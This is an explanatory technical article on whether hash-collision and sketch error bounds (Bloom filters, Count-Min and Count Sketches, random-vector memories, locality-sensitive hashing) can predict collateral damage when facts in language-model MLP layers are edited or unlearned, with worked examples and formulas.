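# Hash collision theory as a model of collateral damage in model editing and unlearning

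## How facts are stored, edited and unlearned in MLP layers

Model editing and machine unlearning change what a trained language model can recall without retraining it from scratch. Editing replaces one fact with another, and unlearning removes a whole body of knowledge. Both often alter facts that should have stayed the same, which is called collateral damage. Hash collision theory deals with a similar problem in data structures. When many items share a small memory, some of them land in the same place, and fairly simple formulas give the odds of this happening. Language models also store many facts in the same weights, so the formulas might apply to them too, depending on how a model stores a fact.

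### One fact on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, its hidden vector. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, and each block adds two things to every vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward layer") then works on one token position at a time, with no exchange between positions. Leaving aside normalisation and constant terms, it turns an input vector x into the output

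m = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its length, and W₂ brings it back to the original size. Most of a model's weights sit in these two matrices. For GPT-3, Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, count 604 million weights in each matrix and about 116 billion across all 96 MLP layers, roughly two-thirds of the total. Many newer models have a gated version with three matrices, in which two of them jointly do the work of W₁ and the last one plays the part of W₂.

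The idea that these layers act as a memory owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated each row of W₁ as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and the matching part of W₂ as the value that the layer adds when the pattern occurs. To check this, they sampled 160 rows from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each row most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every row, such as passages about television shows. But each layer combined the values of many rows rather than retrieving one fact from a single row. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 rows in a layer, and in at least about 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual row's value.

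*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a different unit. The key is the whole activation vector that enters the second matrix, k = σ(W₁ x), and the value is the vector that the second matrix returns, v = W₂ k. One matrix can hold many such pairs, provided that W₂ times each key is close to the right value. Work on editing has largely adopted this usage.

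Their standard example is a fact with three parts: a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in the city of) and an object (Seattle). The model receives the first two parts and has to supply the third. Attention in the early blocks gathers information about the whole name at its last token. In the middle blocks, W₁ and the nonlinearity turn the vector at that token into a key that identifies the Space Needle. W₂ maps this key to a value containing what the model has stored about the Space Needle, including its city, and the block adds the value to the hidden vector. In later blocks, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the city from that vector. Since the relation comes after the subject in this sentence, the key at the subject's last token can only reflect the subject. The layer therefore has to retrieve everything it holds about the Space Needle with the same key, or nearly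 the same one.

Meng and colleagues found evidence for the middle step in an experiment they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single pieces of the undisturbed computation to see which ones raised that probability. Restoring one hidden vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

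A fact need not be stored in any one layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject before the right answer can appear. For most facts, the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one alternative set also sufficed. A calculation that treats a single MLP layer as the memory omits this redundancy.

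### Why facts overlap

Sanderson and Sun give an invented example of how a layer could store facts separately. One row of W₁ is the sum of a "Michael" direction and a "Jordan" direction. The name Michael Jordan scores 2 on that row and Michael Phelps scores 1. The layer then subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so only Michael Jordan gives a positive value, which triggers the column of W₂ that adds "basketball". They go on to explain that real neurons are rarely this clean, and superposition may be the reason.

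In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal (nearly at right angles). Three neurons can represent three features without overlap, but if they must represent six, as in an illustration from *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), some directions have to overlap, and reading out one feature then picks up a little of the others.

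Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is worthwhile because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it arranged all five as a pentagon. The current definition of superposition, given by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, requires both that directions overlap and that some decoder can read each feature back to within a stated error. Sanderson and Sun pass on an estimate that a space with 12,288 dimensions, the number in GPT-3, holds more than 40 billion directions that are all within five degrees of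 a right angle to one another.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a technical condition, the output of an MLP layer equals a weighted sum of the outputs for its stored examples, where each weight depends on how closely the example matches the current query. The margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one then splits into a signal from the fact itself and cross-talk from every other fact in the layer. Changing one fact therefore changes the cross-talk it contributes to the others.

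### What editing and unlearning try to do

An editor starts from a fact such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in the city of, Paris) and swaps the object. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, does this with one calculated change to W₂ in a single layer, so that the matrix returns a new value for the subject's key. The paper's project page shows a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which suggests sights in Rome when asked about places near the tower. An edit should survive rewording in this way, and it should leave everything else alone, a requirement researchers call locality. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines locality strictly, requiring that the model give the same response before and after the edit to any query outside its scope.

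Unlearning has a broader and vaguer target than editing. A developer who wants a model to forget what it knows about biological weapons has no single triple to overwrite. The usual method uses a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. Gradient Difference, a common baseline, trains the model to do worse on the forget set while doing well on the retain set. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the retain set usually comes from a generic benchmark with no stated relation to the forget set. If the target is anthrax, such a benchmark can miss flu, vaccines and basic immunology, where one would expect most of the damage.

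The side effects of both techniques come in three kinds, and they call for different explanations.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports that unlearning a simple fact about a capital city can affect unrelated facts. Editing can also make a model worse at reasoning and question answering, according to earlier findings summarised in *KLOD* (2026).

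Unlearning one fact may also change similar facts. In the same experiment, the weight changes for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine similarity of 0.84. This measures how closely the two updates align in direction, not how much recall was lost. Sondej and Yang's explanation is that there are many ways to make "Paris" less likely, and some of them damage what the model has stored about capitals in general. Editing can have similar effects. When Meng and colleagues used several older methods to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, two of the edited models then described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist.

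Editing a fact may not change its logical consequences. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, he should also become the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Rinberg and colleagues take this example from RippleEdits, a hand-labelled benchmark of such consequences. An edit can even fail to carry over to the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. The memory picture would explain this, since the lookup key is for the Space Needle in the first sentence and for Seattle in the second.

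### Collisions

A hash table stores items so that a computer can find each one without searching through all of them. A parcel shop could do the same by shelving every parcel under the last two digits of the customer's phone number. There are 100 shelves, and for a number ending in 47 the clerk goes straight to shelf 47. If two customers' numbers both end in 47, their parcels share that shelf, which is called a collision. With 30 parcels in the shop and random digits, the chance that a given parcel shares its shelf with another is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25 per cent.

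When a hash table stores each key beside its value, a collision only slows the lookup slightly. Without the keys, a lookup may return the wrong value, or return a value for a key that was never stored. Computer scientists sometimes accept errors of this sort because leaving out the keys saves a lot of space, and they can bound how often the errors occur. The Bloom filter is the best-known example. An MLP layer looks more like a table without keys. All the stored facts contribute to a single matrix, W₂, with no separate record of which fact is responsible for which number.

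Which facts an edit damages depends on how the hash function assigns facts to storage locations. Random hashing puts unrelated facts in the same location, so in a language model the damaged facts would bear no relation to the edit's target. With similarity-preserving hashing, similar facts share locations, so an edit to a fact about one physicist should mostly damage facts about other physicists. Neither scheme explains why an edit fails to update a fact that logically follows from it, because that failure comes from too little overlap between two facts that should change together.

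If the analogy is useful, collision bounds should help predict how much damage an edit or unlearning run does, which facts it affects, and how the damage grows as changes accumulate. This growth matters in practice because models edited many times in sequence may lose the earlier edits. But people can mean different things when they compare an MLP layer to a hash table, and each meaning requires different evidence.

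As a metaphor, the comparison to hash collisions means only that facts share weights, so changing one fact can disturb another. Superposition already implies this. The metaphor is not very informative because almost any experimental result would fit it.

A prediction of averages is easier to prove wrong. It uses the number of stored facts and the size of the layer to calculate the expected disturbance per edit and the rate at which disturbance accumulates. If measured damage were ten times larger than predicted, or grew with the square of the number of edits instead of linearly, the theory would be wrong or at least missing something large. Even if the measurements matched, the theory would not identify which facts were damaged, just as the clerk cannot work out from the 25 per cent figure which parcels share a shelf.

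The most demanding version is to predict how much each other fact will change, based on how far its key overlaps with the key of the edited fact. A researcher with access to a model's weights can in principle do this, by running any sentence through the model and recording its keys. Hu and colleagues derive a coefficient for ROME-style edits that measures this overlap and is zero when two keys are orthogonal after a suitable rescaling. But the overlap predicts changes to the value vector, and a changed value may not produce a different answer if the right answer wins by a wide enough margin. A full test would have to trace the damage from overlapping keys through altered values to wrong answers, and no published study appears to have done that and compared the results with collision bounds.

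## Collision and false-positive bounds for hash-based memories

The bounds come from research on sketches, small data structures that store a large set approximately by letting items share space. Engineers use them in databases, network routers and search engines. The arguments behind the bounds are short, and any step may fail for an MLP layer.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter records which items belong to a set. It has m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions, each of which maps any item to a position from 1 to m. To add an item, the program sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To look an item up, it checks the same positions and returns yes if every bit is 1. The program always returns yes for an item in the set, because bits are never reset to 0. It usually returns no for an item outside the set, but adding other items may have set all of that item's bits to 1, in which case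 the program returns a false positive.

According to *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004), Burton Bloom proposed his filter in 1970, using a hyphenation program as an example. Simple rules hyphenate most words correctly, but perhaps one word in ten needs a dictionary. The filter holds those exceptions. A false positive sends the program to the dictionary for a word the rules could have handled, which wastes a little time.

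To find out how often this happens, suppose that the hash functions spread items over the positions uniformly at random. One write misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/m. Storing n items takes kn writes, so the bit is still 0 afterwards with probability

p = (1 − 1/m)^(kn) ≈ e^(−kn/m)

A false positive requires a 1 at all k positions, which gives a rate of about

f = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

This treats the share of zeros in the array as equal to its average. Broder and Mitzenmacher justify this approximation with a concentration bound, which shows that in a large array the probability that the share differs noticeably from its average is exponentially small.

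Adding hash functions gives an item outside the set more chances to hit a 0, but it also makes each stored item fill more of the array. Rewriting the formula in terms of p gives ln f = −(m/n) · ln p · ln(1 − p), which is symmetric in p and 1 − p and reaches its minimum at p = 1/2. The false-positive rate is therefore lowest when the filter is half full, which requires k = (m/n) ln 2 hash functions and gives a rate of (1/2)^k, or about 0.6185^(m/n).

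For a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, (1/2)^k = 0.01 requires k = log₂ 100, about 6.64. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 9.6 bits per item. Since k must be a whole number, one would use seven hash functions, and the rate is still 1.0 per cent. The filter uses 9.6 bits per item whether the item is a short word or a long web address.

With the same 9.6 bits per item but one hash function instead of seven, the formula gives a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent rather than 1. Storing twice as many items as planned in the seven-hash filter also raises the rate, from 1 per cent to about 16. The filter still returns yes for every stored item, so a check restricted to stored items would not reveal the increase.

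How much of this is due to Bloom's design, and how much would any memory suffer? Broder and Mitzenmacher answer with a counting argument. Take a universe of u possible items, much larger than n. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible states, and each state amounts to a list of the items that get a yes. If the false-positive rate is at most ε, that list has at most n + ε(u − n) members, so the state can only stand for sets of n items chosen from the list. Together the states have to cover every set of n items that one could choose from the whole universe. Dividing the number of all such sets by the number that one state can cover gives roughly (1/ε)^n, and so

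m ≥ n log₂(1/ε)

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the minimum is 6.6 bits per item. A Bloom filter needs 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 times the minimum at any false-positive rate. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) traces the lower bound to Carter and colleagues in 1978 and extends it to memories that return a degree of confidence.

Some schemes reach the minimum. Broder and Mitzenmacher describe one that computes a "perfect" hash function for a particular set, giving each member its own slot. The slot holds a random j-bit code for that member. An item outside the set matches the code in the slot it hashes to with probability 1/2^j. Changing the set requires recomputing the hash function, which takes a lot of computation. A Bloom filter uses 44 per cent more memory than the minimum, but it allows items to be added at any time by setting a few bits to 1.

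### Storing amounts

An MLP layer resembles a sketch more than a Bloom filter, which has no values that an edit could replace. A sketch of this kind stores a number for each item, such as how often users have typed each search term.

*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the Count-Min Sketch, a table of counters with r rows and w cells in each row. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every item to one cell. To add an amount c to an item, the program adds c to the item's counter in each row. To read the item, it returns the smallest of those r counters. If all amounts are positive, other items can only raise a counter, so every counter is either right or too high, and the smallest is the closest to the item's true total.

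The proof of the error bound considers one row first. Any other item lands in the same cell with probability 1/w, so on average the cell holds a fraction 1/w of the weight of everything else in the sketch. Now choose w = e/ε, where e is the base of natural logarithms and ε is the error one is willing to accept. The average excess is then at most ε/e times the total weight. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds e times its average with probability at most 1/e, which means that a single row is off by more than ε times the total weight with at most that probability. The smallest reading is off by so much only if all r rows are, and with r = ln(1/δ) rows the probability of this is at most δ. If aᵢ is the true amount and âᵢ the reading, then

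aᵢ ≤ âᵢ ≤ aᵢ + ε‖a‖₁ with probability at least 1 − δ

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of all stored amounts.

Suppose we accept an error of 0.1 per cent of the total and a failure probability of 1 per cent. The table then has 2,719 cells in each of five rows, or 13,595 counters. If it holds a total weight of one million, an estimate is too high by at most 1,000, with 99 per cent probability. An error of 1,000 is only 2 per cent for a search term with a true count of 50,000, but it means that a term with a true count of 100 may be estimated at 1,100. The error depends on the total weight of the other items in the table, not on the item's own count. Rare items therefore have the largest relative errors, even though they are no more likely to collide.

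By the same reasoning, adding 1,000 to one item's count has a 1 in 2,719 chance of raising another item's counter in a given row, and any such increase is the full 1,000.

When amounts can be negative, other items can pull a counter down as well as up, so the smallest reading is no longer the best one. Cormode and Muthukrishnan instead take the median across the rows, which is within 3ε‖a‖₁ of the true value with probability 1 − δ^(1/4). For the same table, this guarantee is weaker than the one for nonnegative amounts.

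*Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams*, by Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton, describes an earlier design called the Count Sketch. Its table has the same shape, but each row has a second hash function that gives every item a random sign, +1 or −1. The program multiplies an amount by the item's sign before adding it to the cell. To read an item, it multiplies the counter in each row by the same sign, which restores the item's own amount, and takes the median over the rows. Any other item in the cell is equally likely to have the same sign or the opposite one, so its contribution is zero on average and each row's reading is right on average.

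They still scatter around the right value. The variance in one row is at most the sum of the squared amounts of the items that share the cell. With b cells in the row, this sum is on average 1/b times the sum of squares for the whole sketch. A typical error is therefore at most about

‖a‖₂ / √b

where ‖a‖₂, the square root of the sum of squared amounts, is another measure of total weight. The full guarantee of Charikar and colleagues puts the error within eight times a similar quantity that leaves out the few most frequent items, as long as each row has at least eight cells for every item left out. They can leave these out because of the median. A very frequent item ruins the reading in any row where it shares the cell, but it shares the cell in few rows, and the median ignores a minority of bad rows. An average would not.

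Which measure of weight is better depends on how the weight is distributed. With 10,000 items of amount 100 each and rows of 2,719 cells, a reading from one row of the Count-Min Sketch is on average 368 too high, while one from the Count Sketch is typically off by about 192 in either direction. If the number of items quadruples, the Count-Min error also quadruples but the Count Sketch error only doubles, because random signs let most of the added weight cancel. Braverman, Chestnut and colleagues (2015), in *Beating CountSketch for Heavy Hitters in Insertion Streams*, call a guarantee in terms of ‖a‖₂ "considerably stronger" than one in terms of ‖a‖₁. Cormode and Muthukrishnan concede that their bound is often looser for individual readings, since ‖a‖₂ is never larger than ‖a‖₁, but their sketch needs less space. For an error of ε times the weight, it uses a number of cells proportional to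 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for earlier sketches.

If language models resemble either design, the growth of error as edits accumulate should indicate which one. The total error grows in proportion to the number of edits if the individual errors have the same sign, and in proportion to the square root of that number if their signs are random.

### Random vectors as addresses

An MLP layer has no cells in which a fact either is or is not. Its keys are long lists of numbers, and the sketch that comes closest to it uses vectors as addresses. Give every item a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, which serves as its key. To store the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on, multiply each key by its amount and add everything up into a single vector s. To read item i, take the dot product of s with the item's key:

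kᵢ · s = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ cos θᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all other items, and θᵢⱼ is the angle between keys i and j. Orthogonal keys have a cosine of 0 and do not interfere. The cosine between two random keys is small but almost never exactly 0, so almost every pair of items collides a little.

The cosine between two random unit keys in d dimensions has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first key points along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second key. This coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same mean, so each has a mean of 1/d, which is therefore the variance of the cosine. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the density of the angle θ between the keys is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2).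 As d grows, this density concentrates around 90 degrees and approaches a normal curve.

An MLP layer that expands 4,096-dimensional hidden vectors fourfold has keys of dimension d = 16,384. The cosine between two random keys then has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 1/128, or about 0.0078. About two-thirds of pairs are within 0.45 degrees of a right angle, and about 95 per cent are within 0.9 degrees.

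Cai and colleagues also show that among n random vectors, where n is not too large for the dimension d, the largest cosine c satisfies d·c² ≈ 4 ln n − ln ln n, plus a random term that stays bounded in size as n grows. A million vectors form about 500 billion pairs, and for d = 16,384 the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.055, or an angle of 87 degrees. If cosines up to 0.1 in size are acceptable, the tail of the distribution allows more than 10¹⁷ random directions, although no more than 16,384 can be exactly orthogonal.

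Figures like these, and the 40 billion directions that Sanderson and Sun cite for GPT-3, can overstate how much a vector memory holds, because they count only the directions that fit into the space. Reading one item also picks up interference from all the other stored items. With n stored items of amount 1, the interference is a sum of n − 1 cosines with random signs, and its standard deviation is about √(n/d). In 16,384 dimensions, the noise is about 7.8 times as large as the signal for a million items, as large as the signal for 16,384 items, and a tenth as large for 164 items. The number of items that one can read back from a plain sum therefore grows only in proportion to d, while the number of available directions grows exponentially.

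Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove results of this kind for systems that represent symbols by random vectors. In the basic version, each key is a vector of random signs scaled to length 1. They show that, with failure probability at most δ, the dot product of two stored sums is within ε‖v‖‖w‖ of its true value if the dimension is of the order of (1/ε²) log(1/δ), where v and w are the lists of stored amounts. To answer M membership questions correctly about a set of n items, their theorem requires a dimension of the order of n log(M/δ), which grows linearly with the set size but only logarithmically with the number of questions.

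Suppose a vector memory stores each item with amount 1 and counts an item as present whenever its reading is above 0.5. If we treat the interference as normally distributed, a memory with 16,384 dimensions can hold about 760 items at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, or one item for every 22 or so numbers. It also misses about 1 per cent of the items it contains. A Bloom filter with 16,384 bits takes less storage, because each number in the vector memory takes several bits, yet it holds about 1,700 items at the same false-positive rate and misses none of them.

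Clarkson and colleagues treat the Bloom filter and the vector memory as versions of one operation. Each item has a column of numbers, and storing a set means adding its members' columns. In a Bloom filter, each column has k ones and zeros elsewhere, and the filter caps every sum at 1. The vector memory's columns contain no zeros.

This changes how the damage from an edit is spread across other items. Suppose someone adds 1,000 to one item. In a single row of a Count Sketch with 16,384 cells, an average of one in 16,384 other items shifts by the full 1,000, and the rest do not change. In a vector memory with d = 16,384, nearly all the other items shift, typically by about 8. The mean squared shift is 1,000² divided by 16,384 in both cases. But a researcher who checks 100 other items after the edit would miss the damage in the Count Sketch more than 99 times out of 100, and would find small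 shifts in nearly all 100 in the vector memory.

### When similar items collide

None of the hash functions so far take into account how similar items are. Computer scientists developed similarity-preserving hashing, usually called locality-sensitive hashing, to find similar items in large collections. *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002) defines it as hashing in which the probability that two items receive the same hash value equals their similarity on some scale from 0 to 1.

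Charikar's example for vectors uses random hyperplanes. Draw a random vector r and give each item u a single bit, which is 1 if r · u is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. In effect, r defines a flat boundary through the origin, and the bit records the side on which the item lies. To find the probability that two items get the same bit, look only at the plane that contains both of them. The boundary cuts this plane in a line with a random direction. It separates the items only if it passes through the angle θ between them, and the probability of that is θ/π, with θ in radians. Hence

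Pr[same bit] = 1 − θ/π

Two items separated by an angle of 18 degrees agree on a given bit with probability 0.9, and at 72 degrees the probability is 0.6. A single bit therefore barely distinguishes the two cases. An address of 21 independent bits selects one of about 2.1 million cells, and two items share a cell only if all 21 bits agree. The probability of this is 0.9²¹, or about 11 per cent, for the closer pair and 0.6²¹, or about 1 in 46,000, for the more distant pair. The last column of the table gives the corresponding figure for a vector memory whose keys are separated by the same angle, where the share of a write that reaches the other item is the cosine of the angle.

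| Angle between two items | Probability of the same bit | Probability of the same 21-bit cell | Share of a write that spills over in a vector memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 72° | 0.6 | 0.00002 | 0.31 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.0000005 | 0 |

Two items 90 degrees apart share a cell with probability 1 in 2.1 million, exactly the same as any pair under random hashing into the same number of cells. Hyperplane hashing therefore gives unrelated items the same collision rate as random hashing and adds collisions among related ones. Items 18 degrees apart collide about 230,000 times as often as under random hashing. The vector memory is far less selective. An item 72 degrees from the edited one receives almost a third of the edit in a vector memory, although the two almost never share a cell under hyperplane hashing.

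Kirsch and Mitzenmacher, in *Distance-Sensitive Bloom Filters*, built such hash functions into a Bloom filter. The filter tests whether a query is close to some stored item, so a yes for a near neighbour is intended. They work mainly with bit strings and measure distance as the share of positions where two strings differ. Each of k hash functions samples a fixed number of random positions from the string and uses the bits there as an address in its own array. Two strings agree at one sampled position with probability 1 minus their distance, so distances of 0.1 and 0.4 give the same probabilities as angles of 18 and 72 degrees.

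To store a string, the program writes a 1 at the string's address in each of the k arrays. For a query, it counts the arrays that have a 1 at the query's address and reports "close" if the count reaches a threshold, set at half the number of matches expected for a close string. For 1,000 stored strings, with "close" meaning distance at most 0.1 and "far" at least 0.4, Kirsch and Mitzenmacher's formula gives 21 sampled positions. Even a close string then matches in only 11 per cent of the arrays, so the program can't require a match in all k, as an ordinary Bloom filter does. A far query finds a 1 in any one array with probability at most 1,000 × 0.6²¹, or about 2 per cent.

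In Kirsch and Mitzenmacher's experiments on random strings of 65,536 bits, a filter with 25 arrays wrongly answered "close" to 2.4 per cent of far queries and missed 0.04 per cent of close ones. These results look better than the theory allows. With five arrays, a close string at distance 0.1 should have no match at all about 56 per cent of the time, but they report a miss rate of 12 per cent. The reported rates fit distances of 0.05 and 0.2, half the stated values. That would happen if the test program replaced the selected bits with random ones, since about half of them would then keep their old value. The formula is probably a better guide than the measured rates.

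The filter also needs a lot of space. Its 25 arrays of 2.1 million bits use about 52,000 bits for each of the 1,000 stored strings, compared with 9.6 for an ordinary Bloom filter with a 1 per cent error rate. It scales badly because storing more strings gives a far query more chances of an accidental match. The addresses must then be longer, which makes close strings match less often. For a million strings, the same formula gives 38 sampled positions. Each array would need 275 billion bits, and a close string would match in under 2 per cent of arrays. Kirsch and Mitzenmacher conclude that their construction stays efficient for large sets only if the distance that counts as close shrinks in proportion to 1/log n as the number of stored strings, n, grows.

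The result in their analysis most relevant to collateral damage is that the probability that a query finds a 1 in an array is at most the sum, over all stored items, of each item's probability of colliding with the query. Under random hashing every term is the same, so for a given array size the sum depends only on the number of items. Under similarity-preserving hashing it also depends on how similar the items are to the query. Suppose 1,000 items are stored in 2.1 million cells. With random hashing, a given item shares its cell with 0.0005 others on average. With similarity-preserving hashing, if 20 of the others lie within 18 degrees of it and the rest are at right angles to it, it shares its cell with at least two on average, even though the table is almost empty. A researcher who knew only the number of facts in a layer and the layer's size would predict almost no interference in either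 case, and in the second the prediction would be too low by a factor of more than 4,000.

### What the bounds assume

The probabilities in these results come from choosing the hash functions at random, without regard to the data. Broder and Mitzenmacher assume perfectly random functions. Cormode and Muthukrishnan use a much weaker condition, that any two items collide in a row with probability at most 1/w, but the functions must still be drawn independently of the items. Without that independence, the bounds can fail badly. In the parcel shop, if a phone company gave a whole street numbers ending in 47, the street's parcels would fill one shelf and leave most of the others empty. Training a network produces keys that depend on the data. These keys could be worse than random ones if they bunch together for similar subjects, or better if they are exactly orthogonal, which is possible for up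 to 16,384 facts and would eliminate interference. The random case is therefore a baseline for a trained model, and its guarantee does not carry over.

The sketches that store amounts also assume that every write is an addition at a fixed address. Cormode's *Count-Min Sketch* describes updates as additions to or subtractions from the entries of a vector. The order of the updates doesn't matter, and subtracting an amount exactly undoes its addition. Charikar and colleagues use this to compare two streams of search queries by subtracting one sketch from the other. A Bloom filter doesn't allow exact deletion, because a 1 doesn't record how many items wrote it, so clearing it to delete one item may remove others. Gradient training is even less like simple addition, because the size and direction of each step depend on the current weights, and changing earlier layers also changes the keys that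 later layers use for lookup.

The designer of a sketch decides in advance what counts as an error. For a Bloom filter, an error is reporting that an item was stored when it wasn't. For a Count-Min Sketch, it is the difference between the estimated count and the true one. Kirsch and Mitzenmacher's filter requires a distance measure and two cut-offs, and it has no guarantee for queries that fall between the cut-offs. Nobody has specified a distance between facts for a language model, and it is not obvious whether two facts about one person should count as closer than two facts with the same relation. The distance would have to come from the model's own keys.

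Most of the results above are upper limits. Some have generous constants, such as the factor of eight in the Count Sketch, and the theorems of Clarkson and colleagues leave their constants unspecified. Measured damage far below such a limit would be consistent with it, but would give little evidence about whether a model stores facts in the same way. The averages used in the proofs are more useful for a test because measured damage can be either above or below them. These averages are a fraction 1/w of the total weight for a row of counters, and a variance of 1/d per unit of squared weight for random keys.

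## An MLP layer treated as a sketch of its facts

The natural way to apply these averages to an MLP layer in a language model is to treat each fact as an item, its key as the address, and the weights of the second matrix, W₂, as the cells. The simplest memory of this kind is the linear associative memory, or Hebbian memory, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972.

### Looking up one fact among many

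To store a fact with key k and value v, form the outer product vkᵀ. This is a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number in v times the c-th number in k. The memory adds up the outer products of all its facts:

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

To look up fact j, multiply W by its key. If all keys have length 1, the result is

W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ)

where the sum runs over all facts other than j. The first term is the right value. The rest is cross-talk: every other fact adds its own value, weighted by how far its key overlaps with key j. This is the vector memory from the previous section, except that each item stores a vector instead of a single amount.

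Suppose the memory stores three facts whose keys have only two entries: the Eiffel Tower with key (1, 0), the Colosseum with (0, 1) and the Prado with (0.6, 0.8). Three keys in two dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, and the Prado's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 0.6 and with the Colosseum's by 0.8. Let the values be Paris = (1, 0, 0), Rome = (0, 1, 0) and Madrid = (0, 0, 1), so that each number in the output is the score of one city. W then has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An edit that moves the Prado to Paris adds the Paris vector minus the Madrid vector at the Prado's key.

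| Key | Scores for Paris, Rome, Madrid before the edit | Scores after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1, 0, 0.6 | 1.6, 0, 0 |
| Colosseum | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 1, 0 |
| Prado | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1.6, 0.8, 0 |

If we take the highest-scoring city as the memory's answer, all three facts are correct before the edit, and the edit changes only the Prado's answer. But it also raises the Colosseum's score for Paris from 0 to 0.8, because the Colosseum's key has an overlap of 0.8 with the Prado's. If the edit had written Paris with a strength of 1.5 to make the new answer more certain, the Colosseum would score 1.2 for Paris and 1 for Rome, and its answer would change to Paris.

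### Hashed cells and dense keys

A single row of a Count Sketch is a linear associative memory with very sparse keys. Each item's key has one nonzero entry, +1 or −1, at the position the hash function selects. Each column of W is then a cell holding the signed sum of its items' values. Multiplying W by a key picks out one column and restores the sign. The overlap between two items' keys is +1 or −1 if the items share a cell and 0 otherwise. The keys of an MLP layer have thousands of nonzero entries, so most overlaps have a magnitude between 0 and 1. Clarkson and colleagues use the same framework to analyse Bloom filters, vector memories and Hopfield networks, an early neural model of associative memory, but they do not analyse transformers.

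Hashed storage also works in models that learn their weights. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2009) describes a spam filter for 433,167 email users, each with personal word weights on top of a shared set. With 40 million distinct words, storing these weights separately would take about 16 trillion weights. Instead, the filter hashed every pair of user and word to a cell in one table, with a random sign, and gradient descent trained the table directly. With about 4 million cells, the personal filters let through up to 30 per cent less spam than a single shared filter at the same rate of false alarms. A score from this table equals the right score plus two errors, one from collisions among the user's own words and one from other users' weights. The error from other users' weights is zero on average. Its variance is the squared size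 of those weights times the squared size of the email, divided by the number of cells, the same form as the cross-talk between random keys.

One very large weight can still spoil a score if it lands in the wrong cell. Weinberger and colleagues therefore suggest storing frequent words in several cells, so that no single collision matters much. Networks that have to memorise may spread their contents much further. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes a small MLP that learned a random table of bits at about 2 bits per weight, with the solution spread over all its neurons. The best hand-built solution in the report reached only 1.58 bits per weight, so it remains unclear how the network reaches 2.

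### Where an MLP layer departs from a sketch

Weinberger and colleagues fixed their hash functions before training, whereas a transformer learns its keys, which may cluster for similar subjects. Even with a random W₁, the nonlinearity makes keys overlap. A ReLU leaves no negative entries, so the dot product of two keys can't be negative. For two inputs at right angles, a standard calculation gives keys with a cosine of about 1/π, or 0.32, rather than 0. An edit that simply added an outer product would apply nearly a third of its change to every other fact. If many edits wrote the same new value, these errors would add up as they do in a Count-Min Sketch, instead of cancelling as in a Count Sketch.

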